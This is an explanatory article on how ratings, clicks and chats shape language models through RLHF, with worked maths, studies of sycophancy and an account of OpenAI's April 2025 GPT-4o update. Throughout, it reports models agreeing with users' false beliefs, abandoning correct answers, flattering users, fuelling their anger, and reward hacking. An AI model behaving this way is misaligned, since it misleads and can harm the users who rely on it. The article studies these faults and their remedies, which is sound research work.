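# How user feedback shapes language models: sycophancy, biased values, uniform outputs and model collapse

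## How ratings, clicks and chats reach a language model

A large language model is a computer program that writes text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Developers train the models on very large collections of text, then adjust them using records of human judgement, such as which of two answers a paid rater preferred, whether a user clicked a thumbs-up, and how people responded in earlier chats. These records do much to make chatbots useful, but researchers have also traced several faults to them. Models can agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy), reflect the values of whoever did the rating, and give answers that resemble one another (homogenisation). A related fault, model collapse, can appear when developers train new models on the output of older ones and rare content drops out.

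### The training pipeline

Developers begin with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned". The model's predictions are close to random at first, but they improve over millions of sentences as training makes small changes to its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Because "right", "around" and "back" would all fit, the model learns to assign a probability to each possible next word. Later stages of training shift those probabilities.

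A pretrained model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. For example, it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers therefore use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate good answers to sample prompts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), humans or existing models write these answers.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward, and an update makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. For some tasks the reward doesn't depend on opinion, such as when code is scored by whether it passes its tests. Most chatbot requests can't be checked this way, so developers derive the reward from human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

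Companies mix human approval with other rewards. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, compliance with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour) and whether users like the answers. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, combines people's ratings with Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. Each company decides how much weight to give human approval, and outsiders can rarely inspect that decision.

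### Three routes from people to the model

Developers have the most control over feedback from paid annotators, because they choose the prompts, write the instructions and can check the work. They show an annotator a prompt with two or more answers and ask which is best. The resulting records are called preference data. Anthropic describes reviewers who evaluate responses for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. However, annotators usually have not asked the question themselves and will not be affected by the answer.

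Users of a live product supply a second kind of evidence. A user signal is any action that the company logs as a judgement: a thumbs-up, an emoji, a request to regenerate an answer, a decision to keep chatting. These signals are plentiful and cost little to collect, and they come from people with a real problem to solve. But users are judging answers that have just flattered or contradicted them, and nobody has given them a definition of a good answer.

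A company can turn user signals into a reward for training a model, or use them to help decide which model to release. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days. It also runs A/B tests in which a small number of users try a candidate model while the company looks at their ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These tests don't change the model's parameters, but if the company tends to release the candidates that users like, user approval still shapes the product over successive versions.

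The remaining route is model-written text that returns as training data. People post chatbot answers on public web pages, and crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot collect public pages for training. Logged chats include the model's replies as well as the user's messages. Developers also generate such text deliberately and call it synthetic data. OpenAI reports using it increasingly, for example to create prompts and multilingual examples where other data are sparse. Meta uses it to fill similar gaps and to label existing data. People influence what returns by choosing which outputs to keep or post. Researchers call it recursive training when each generation of models learns from the output of the one before.

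The routes overlap, since a single conversation can supply a user's prompt, a model's response, a reviewer's assessment and a new response to imitate. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes trained reviewers who read a subset of users' chats, judge whether the responses were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models.

### Turning comparisons into a reward

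Annotators can compare only a limited number of answers, while reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer the model produces. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgements and assign each answer a number. The usual link between the numbers and the judgements is the Bradley–Terry formula, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

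Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, and σ converts their difference into the probability that people choose A over B. Equal rewards give 50%. If people choose A 62% of the time, the difference is the natural logarithm of 0.62/0.38, or about 0.49. A difference of 1 corresponds to 73%, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

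The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so a reward of 4 means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave all the predictions unchanged. It also summarises a whole population's preferences in one score per answer. If A beats B 62% of the time, the difference in their rewards is 0.49, whether everyone leans slightly toward A or 62 people in 100 firmly want A and the other 38 firmly want B.

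The number also doesn't show why annotators preferred A. They may have chosen it because it was more accurate, because it was longer, or because it agreed with the opinion in the prompt. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) contrasts reward models with rewards from unit tests or proof checkers. If a test or checker favours bad answers, somebody specified it wrongly, but a reward model that favours bad answers may be working as designed, because its task is to reproduce the preferences in the data.

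### Pushing the model toward high reward

With a reward in hand, the developer could simply train the model to score as high as possible. That would be risky, since a reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble those it learned from. The standard objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the starting point:

maximise (average reward) − (1/β) × KL(trained model ‖ base policy)

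The base policy is the model before optimisation against the reward, viewed as a probability distribution over answers. In the pipeline above it is normally the fine-tuned model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from it, and equals zero when the two are identical. The optimisation strength β sets the price of moving: the larger β is, the cheaper it becomes to drift. (Many papers, including most of those on direct preference optimisation, use β for the inverse quantity, so that a large value there means little drift.)

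This problem has an exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y,

new probability of y = base probability of y × e^(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one again. Each answer keeps its old probability as a starting weight, training multiplies that weight by an exponential of the reward, and the final division renormalises the result. An answer that the base policy could never give stays impossible.

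Suppose, for example, that the base policy gives answer A 30% of the time and answer B 70%, and that annotators prefer A in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.49. The share of A rises to 41% with β = 1, 83% with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10. At the highest setting the model almost always gives A, although annotators preferred B in 38% of comparisons. This happens without any change in their preferences or any error in the reward model.

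The exponential also raises the share of rare answers with very high scores. An answer with a base probability of 1% and a reward 3 points above all the others makes up 17% of the output at β = 1 and about 80% at β = 2. If that high score is an error of the reward model, strong optimisation will train the model to give the wrongly rewarded answer most of the time. This is one form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Real training only approximates these figures. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) are meant to reach this solution and come close when they run nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

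Best-of-N sampling is a simpler way to use a reward model that leaves the language model's parameters unchanged. The system draws N answers from the base policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. N replaces β as the control on how strongly the reward affects the output. In the example with A and B, the system returns A whenever at least one of the N draws is A, which happens 76% of the time for N = 4 and 97% for N = 10.

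Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so it would treat A the same way if its lead were 5 points instead of 0.49. Shapira and colleagues describe how it reweights each answer using the answer's quantile U, the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher. Leaving ties aside, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). For N = 10, a median answer keeps about 2% of its original probability, and the highest-scoring answers become about ten times as likely. The factor can't exceed N, so the rare answer from the previous example would rise from 1% to just under 10%.

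Two further methods train on preferences without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the exponential formula so that an answer's reward is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the model being trained and its probability under the base policy. It then fits these implied rewards directly to the recorded comparisons. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), named after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses, needs only a "good" or "bad" label on each answer, which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down provides.

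### What providers' policies allow

A company's terms determine how much of this material it can take from its own users. The companies' current policies set out what they may do with a chat, but are much vaguer about which stage of training it would be used in.

OpenAI uses individual users' chats for training by default on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Users can opt out, but only for new conversations. When Google's Keep Activity setting is on, Google uses saved chats to improve its services, which includes training generative models. Both companies also offer temporary chats that they do not use for training.

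In 2025, Anthropic changed its policy on using chats for training. Under its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, existing users of the Free, Pro and Max plans had to choose by 8 October whether to allow training if they wanted to keep using Claude. For those who allow it, the company keeps data for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic presents the change as giving users a choice. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because chats previously entered training only if a user enabled the setting and now do so unless the user disables it. The default probably affects how much data reaches training more than the wording does, since many people leave settings unchanged. Users still control this setting under the privacy policy in force since 8 July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Updates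 to our Privacy Policy*.

Meta lists a wider range of training sources, including public Facebook and Instagram posts and people's interactions with its AI features. In a clarification of 27 March 2026 to *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), Meta adds that it may train on messages that people choose to share with those features. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot and xAI's Grok also collect conversations to improve their responses.

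AI companies apply looser rules to rated chats than to other chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that when someone who has opted out rates a response, the entire conversation may be used for training. When a user with Keep Activity off sends feedback to Google, the last 24 hours of their chats are included as context. Under Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), the company may store the whole conversation behind a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for up to five years and train models on it. Wheeler notes that Anthropic may process such feedback even from people who have opted out. Among users who decline training, the conversations most likely to reach a model are therefore the ones that pleased or annoyed them enough to leave a rating.

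By default, OpenAI does not train on data from its business products or its API, which other companies use to build on its models. Anthropic's consumer terms, which it changed in 2025, do not cover its commercial services. User signals at both companies therefore come mainly from individuals with personal accounts, who ask for personal advice as well as help with work that somebody will later check.

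## Preference ratings that reward agreement

If raters tend to choose answers that agree with the user, a reward model will learn to score agreement highly, and training can then make a language model more sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) carried out the first systematic study of sycophancy in commercial assistants, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Anthropic initially released in October 2023. Earlier tests had mostly used artificial prompts in which users stated their views before asking a question. The researchers used more realistic tasks, then looked for a cause in the human ratings.

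### Five assistants, four tasks

Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. In the feedback task, the user asked the assistant to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem, and added a remark such as "I really like the argument" or "I really dislike the argument". The assistants' comments became more positive or more negative to match the remark, even though the text was the same.

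In the second task, the user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Assistants also sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, even after saying they were highly confident in the correct answer.

Accuracy also fell, by up to 27%, when the user suggested a wrong answer but added "but I'm really not sure". Llama 2 showed the largest drop and GPT-4 the smallest. The last task used 15 famous poems that every assistant could attribute to the right poet. The researchers wrote 300 prompts that named the wrong poet and asked for an analysis, and the assistants often went along with the error. Claude 2, for example, discussed a John Donne poem as the work of Sylvia Plath.

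Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant should sometimes defer to a user who challenges it. But deference wasn't justified in the poetry test, because the assistants had already shown that they knew who wrote each poem.

### What the raters preferred

Developers had used human feedback to train all five assistants. To find out what such feedback rewards, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, conciseness and agreement with the user's beliefs. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features were equal.

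The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in data it had not seen. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same dataset, reached about 72%, so the 23 features captured nearly everything the larger model could use. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although not always the top one. Its effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56% against an otherwise similar answer. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

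However, agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined hh-rlhf and two other datasets, using a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and to score each answer from 0 (a strong challenge) to 6 (explicit validation). In hh-rlhf, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset of ratings from five countries.

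Much of this preference for agreement was harmless. In hh-rlhf, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim. On invalid moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. Human ratings therefore differ in how much they reward sycophancy, and a developer has to check the cases where the user is wrong to know what a dataset rewards.

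Even a preference for agreeing with valid claims could cause problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, but a model may still learn a general association between agreeing and being rewarded.

### What optimisation did to Claude

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model (they call it a preference model) that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. They used it for best-of-N sampling, with N up to 32, on answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N grew, the selected answers became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a wrong attribution.

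The reward model could have picked less sycophantic answers. The researchers made a second version by adding a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement, to the start of each conversation the model scored. The answers picked using this version were consistently less sycophantic than those picked using the original.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated misattributions both became more common. Misattributions had become less common under best-of-N, even though both procedures used the same reward model. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so a reward model's effect can't be predicted from the reward model alone.

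In another test, on 266 common misconceptions, the reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a short correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections were as brief as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". The reward model usually scored corrections higher when they explained the user's mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer above them 45% of the time.

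Similarly, crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, and the researchers had barred them from looking up the facts. A persuasive falsehood can therefore win favorable ratings from people who have no stake in it but can't tell that it is false.

### Sycophancy before preference training

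Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. Sharma and colleagues concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed, but they didn't measure how much.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, did so for SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models whose developers published a copy from each stage of training. The researchers ran three benchmarks on every copy. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct maths or medical answer when the user pushes back. The Perez benchmark measures how often a model sides with the opinions in a user's self-description, so 50% is neutral. ELEPHANT measures sycophancy in personal advice, including validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance and accepting the user's framing. The table gives sycophancy scores in per cent.

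| Benchmark | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
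| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Before it, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of their later score. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase came between pretraining and the end of fine-tuning. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the Perez benchmark, came during a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which do not depend on anyone's opinion.

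Yang and colleagues then looked for the source of the sycophancy in the training data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished sycophantic answers from others, and measured how strongly different training examples produced it. Fine-tuning examples produced it about as strongly as preference examples did, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples, so the preference data wasn't the main source. Still, the chosen answers in the preference data produced the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones for all three models, so the preferences did favour sycophancy.

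These results don't fully rule out human ratings as a cause of sycophancy. The models are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and other models wrote much of their fine-tuning data. Those other models had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human ratings.

### How training amplifies agreement

Preference training can increase or reduce a fault that a model already has. Shapira and colleagues worked out when each happens. For a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief, let A equal 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. The average of A is then the share of answers that agree.

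In the exact solution to the training objective, the new share of agreeing answers is the base policy's average of A × e^(β × r), divided by Z, which is the base policy's average of e^(β × r). Subtracting the old share gives

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(β × r)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance under the base policy, which is positive when agreeing answers tend to have larger values of e^(β × r) than correcting ones. Since Z is always positive, sycophancy rises exactly when the covariance is positive. To get the result for a whole set of prompts, one averages the change over them.

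Because A can only be 0 or 1, the formula also has a more concrete form. Let p be the share of the base policy's answers that agree, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of e^(β × r) among agreeing and correcting answers:

change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The factor p × (1 − p) is close to zero when the base policy nearly always agrees with the user or nearly always corrects them. Preference ratings therefore have little effect on a model that consistently gives the right answer, but they can greatly change one that sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects.

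When optimisation is weak, e^(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and the change is approximately

β × p × (1 − p) × (reward gap)

The reward gap for a prompt is the average reward of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones. If β is small enough, agreement on that prompt goes up when the gap is positive and down when it is negative.

Suppose that raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, which means a reward gap of about 0.5. Suppose also that all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, that the base policy agrees 20% of the time, and that β = 2. The initial odds of agreement are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by e^(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, which raises the odds to 0.68 and agreement to 40%. If raters preferred the correction by the same margin, training would divide the odds by 2.7, and agreement would fall to about 8%. The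 weak-optimisation formula predicts 36% and 4%, which is the right direction in both cases but already about 4 percentage points too low at β = 2.

The result also depends on how often the base policy already agrees. With the same gap and β, agreement would rise from 1% to less than 3%, or from 50% to 73%. With β = 10, even a 56% preference for agreement, about the largest effect of any feature in hh-rlhf, would raise agreement from 20% to 74%.

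With strong optimisation, however, the average gap may predict the wrong direction of change, because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest rewards. In an example that Shapira and colleagues construct, every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, most correcting answers have a reward of 0, and a few correcting answers have a very high reward. If those few are 10% of the corrections and each has a reward of 5, the agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Weak training therefore slightly increases agreement, from 20% to about 21% at β = 0.2. At β = 1, the highly rewarded corrections carry much more weight, and agreement drops to 4%. Strong optimisation can also increase agreement when corrections score better on average, if a few sycophantic answers have very high rewards.

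Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule. The change in agreement is N times the covariance between A and U^(N−1), where U is the answer's reward quantile. This result is exact for the procedure and doesn't assume that training reaches an optimum.

### Where the reward gap comes from

Raters' preference for agreement shows up directly only in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Comparisons between two agreeing answers, or between two corrections, don't measure it directly. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the log-odds of that choice are ln(P / (1 − P)). If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters exactly, the average of these log-odds over mixed pairs equals the reward gap.

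Because the average is over log-odds, raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a reward gap that favours correction. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing answers each beat a correction 62% of the time, but the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of their comparisons with corrections, yet the reward gap is about −0.02, which slightly favours correction. A developer who only counts how often raters choose agreement can therefore misjudge the effect of training.

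Real preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which the average log-odds favour agreement but the best-fitting reward model favours correction. They also show that this can't happen if the raters' bias is large enough compared with the reward model's average error on mixed pairs.

This bias is a preference for whatever the user believes, so it can arise even if raters don't lean toward one side of a debate. A reward model could favour agreement both with a user who thinks a policy works and with one who thinks it fails. Balancing a dataset between the two sides of an issue wouldn't remove this bias.

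### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap with questions from Sharma and colleagues' benchmark. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's position and 64 with an instruction to be accurate and correct any mistake. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons.

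The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and on a slightly larger share of "Are you sure?" challenges. The share was similar for all three reward models, despite their range in size from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On most prompts the correcting answers had the higher average reward, which may help explain why Sharma and colleagues saw some kinds of sycophancy decrease under optimisation.

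The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a separate fine-tuned model. As N increased, sycophancy rose where the gap favoured agreement and fell where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts. A version of the same model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned version, although this is a single comparison.

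The instructed answers are the weakest part of the evidence. An instruction to support the user is likely to produce warmer and more confident writing as well as agreement, and the reward models' scores may reflect the tone rather than the agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain nothing to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The best-of-N test avoids part of the problem because its answers came from a model without these instructions.

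The theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a language model that reaches the exact optimum, and real training achieves neither. The reward models in the tests were also small and public, while companies often use much larger private ones. So the 30 to 40% figure is evidence that the problem is common in open reward models, but it isn't an estimate for ChatGPT or Claude.

### Penalising agreement

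The same mathematics suggests a remedy. If training rewards agreement too much, the developer can subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if this is negative

In the example with 62% and β = 2, the penalty is 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. Of all the policies that do not increase agreement, the one this penalty produces is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training. The model should therefore keep as much as possible of what else it learned from the ratings. Setting a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so a developer could use one value for all prompts with false beliefs.

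This penalty keeps sycophancy at its starting level but does not lower it. Models like those of Yang and colleagues, which had most of their sycophancy by the end of fine-tuning, would keep a high rate. A developer would need a larger penalty or better fine-tuning data to reduce it.

The developer also needs a reliable way to detect agreement. People often imply their beliefs, and a model can endorse them through emphasis or omission without saying "you're right". If the detector misses these cases, strong optimisation will tend to push the model towards them. The penalty also has to depend on whether the user is wrong, because penalising all agreement would train the model to contradict people who are right.

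Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but others have tested similar ideas. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) to detect signs of sycophancy inside a reward model. Subtracting the probe's output from the reward made several open models less sycophantic.

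A more recent approach includes sycophancy in the rubric that determines the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested this by asking models to evaluate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties for sycophancy shrank the difference between the two evaluations in all three models, including on types of text not used in training. Some difference remained, partly because the grading was imprecise. If the grader mistakenly gives the more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score, even a very large penalty will favour the wrong answer.

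Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, use a method that works without a detector. It samples a group of responses to the same true/false question, each containing an answer and a prediction of how the group will answer. A response gets a higher reward if its answer is more common than the group predicted, and if its own prediction is accurate. For example, if 60% of the group answers "true" when the typical prediction was 40%, each "true" answer gets ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, plus a score for its prediction. The researchers prove that in a large group, under their assumptions about how models form answers, a sycophantic response gets a lower reward on average than an honest one.

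On their benchmark, the share of answers that the model reversed under pressure from the user fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The method matched two existing techniques that need correct answers for training, but it needed considerably more computation. It also rewards answers that match the model's existing beliefs, which helps only if those beliefs are right. It is hard to see how true/false questions would carry over to personal advice, where much of the sycophancy on ELEPHANT appears.

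Another option is to replace human raters with feedback based on written rules or oversight by other models. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this, because such feedback need not inherit the raters' biases. But it can acquire similar ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model with each rubric and with one that favoured the opposite value. The model wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests when the rubric emphasised the value and 36.9% when it favoured the opposite. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values moved the results in both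 directions.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that five recent reward models still had known biases toward sycophancy, length and overconfidence. Correcting only one of these biases can shift optimisation pressure toward the others, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). For instance, penalising agreement could train a model to use more confident wording instead, which developers would miss if they tested only for sycophancy.

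### Rating answers to one's own prompts

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kind or supportive, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the belief, so the agreeing answer looks correct to them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person is most likely to hold the mistaken belief. They conjecture, but have not tested, that such ratings produce more sycophantic reward models and language models than ratings by independent people.

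The existing evidence is suggestive at best. Users voting on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the raters in Community Alignment did not. But the two projects differed in their prompts, instructions and recruitment, any of which could explain the different results. Independent raters can favour agreement too, as the crowdworkers who chose persuasive misconceptions did. A direct test would ask the people who wrote the prompts and strangers to rate the same answers, then train a reward model on each set of ratings.

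If the conjecture is right, it matters most for feedback from live products, because the person rating a response is normally the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI added one such signal, the thumbs-up in ChatGPT, to GPT-4o's training in April 2025.

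## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI had adjusted the model's personality and helpfulness several times since launching it in May 2024. It expected the April update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because ChatGPT had started to flatter users and agree with them far too readily.

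### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives at the start of every conversation. Such a change takes effect quickly because it needs no training, but it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

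Besides flattery, OpenAI's account mentions answers that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Tests that check whether a model gives up a correct answer under pressure would miss much of this, because the user may not have said anything false. For example, a user might be furious with a relative and want encouragement to cut off contact. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, a definition that covers such cases better.

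OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, a short post on 29 April titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The second, on 2 May, described how OpenAI trains and reviews its updates and what it thought had gone wrong. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the first post as thin but welcomed the second.

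### The cause OpenAI gave

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, fresher data and memory (ChatGPT's ability to draw on a user's earlier conversations). One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

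OpenAI stated as fact that the update added the new reward and that the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It was more tentative about the link between the two, which it presented as an "early assessment" in which each change "may have played a part". It wrote that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers and so "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

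A simple calculation shows how a new reward could have this effect without replacing the old one. Suppose the primary reward is 0.5 points higher for correcting a user's false belief than for agreeing with it, while a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is 1 point higher for agreeing. (OpenAI has not published the real values.) As in the earlier example, the model agrees 20% of the time before training, and β = 2. Training on the primary reward alone would reduce agreement to about 8%. If the thumbs reward made up a fifth of the total, the combined reward would still be 0.2 points higher for correction, but agreement would fall only to 14%. At a third, the two rewards would cancel out and agreement would stay at 20%. At a half, it would rise to 29%.

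The same arithmetic may help explain why the changes looked good separately. OpenAI normally tests many training adjustments independently, then combines them into one model. In the example, a change that moves a fifth of the weight away from the primary reward would still leave the model less sycophantic than it was before training, but two such changes together would raise agreement to 23%. Memory and fresher data may have worked quite differently. To separate the effects, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change left out at a time, and it reported no such experiment in its explanation.

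It is also unclear whether OpenAI had trained its models on thumbs ratings before the April update. In its first explanation, OpenAI said it already used the ratings to teach its models, but in the second it described them as an additional reward that the update introduced. Willison took the second to mean that the ratings had not served as a reward before, which surprised him because the company had been collecting them for a couple of years. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in another part of training.

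Thumbs ratings are useful because, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a user with a mistaken belief may also give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects it. Meta has trained on a similar signal, emoji reactions. OpenAI's explanation does not include the share of thumbs-up ratings that went to sycophantic answers, so outsiders can't calculate the reward gap in its data.

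### Why the review missed it

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on the new model before releasing it. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic answer can harm a user who asked for nothing dangerous.

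None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as mirroring (a model imitating the user) and emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

The company also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. OpenAI later concluded that these tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy. The tests were also a poor independent check on the new reward, because thumbs ratings were now part of both. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well in a test that counts them, whether or not its advice is sound.

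The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few subjective impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

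The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported a clearer warning. According to its report, the candidate model, labeled "HH" internally, won the A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. Management reportedly prioritized engagement metrics and approved it anyway.

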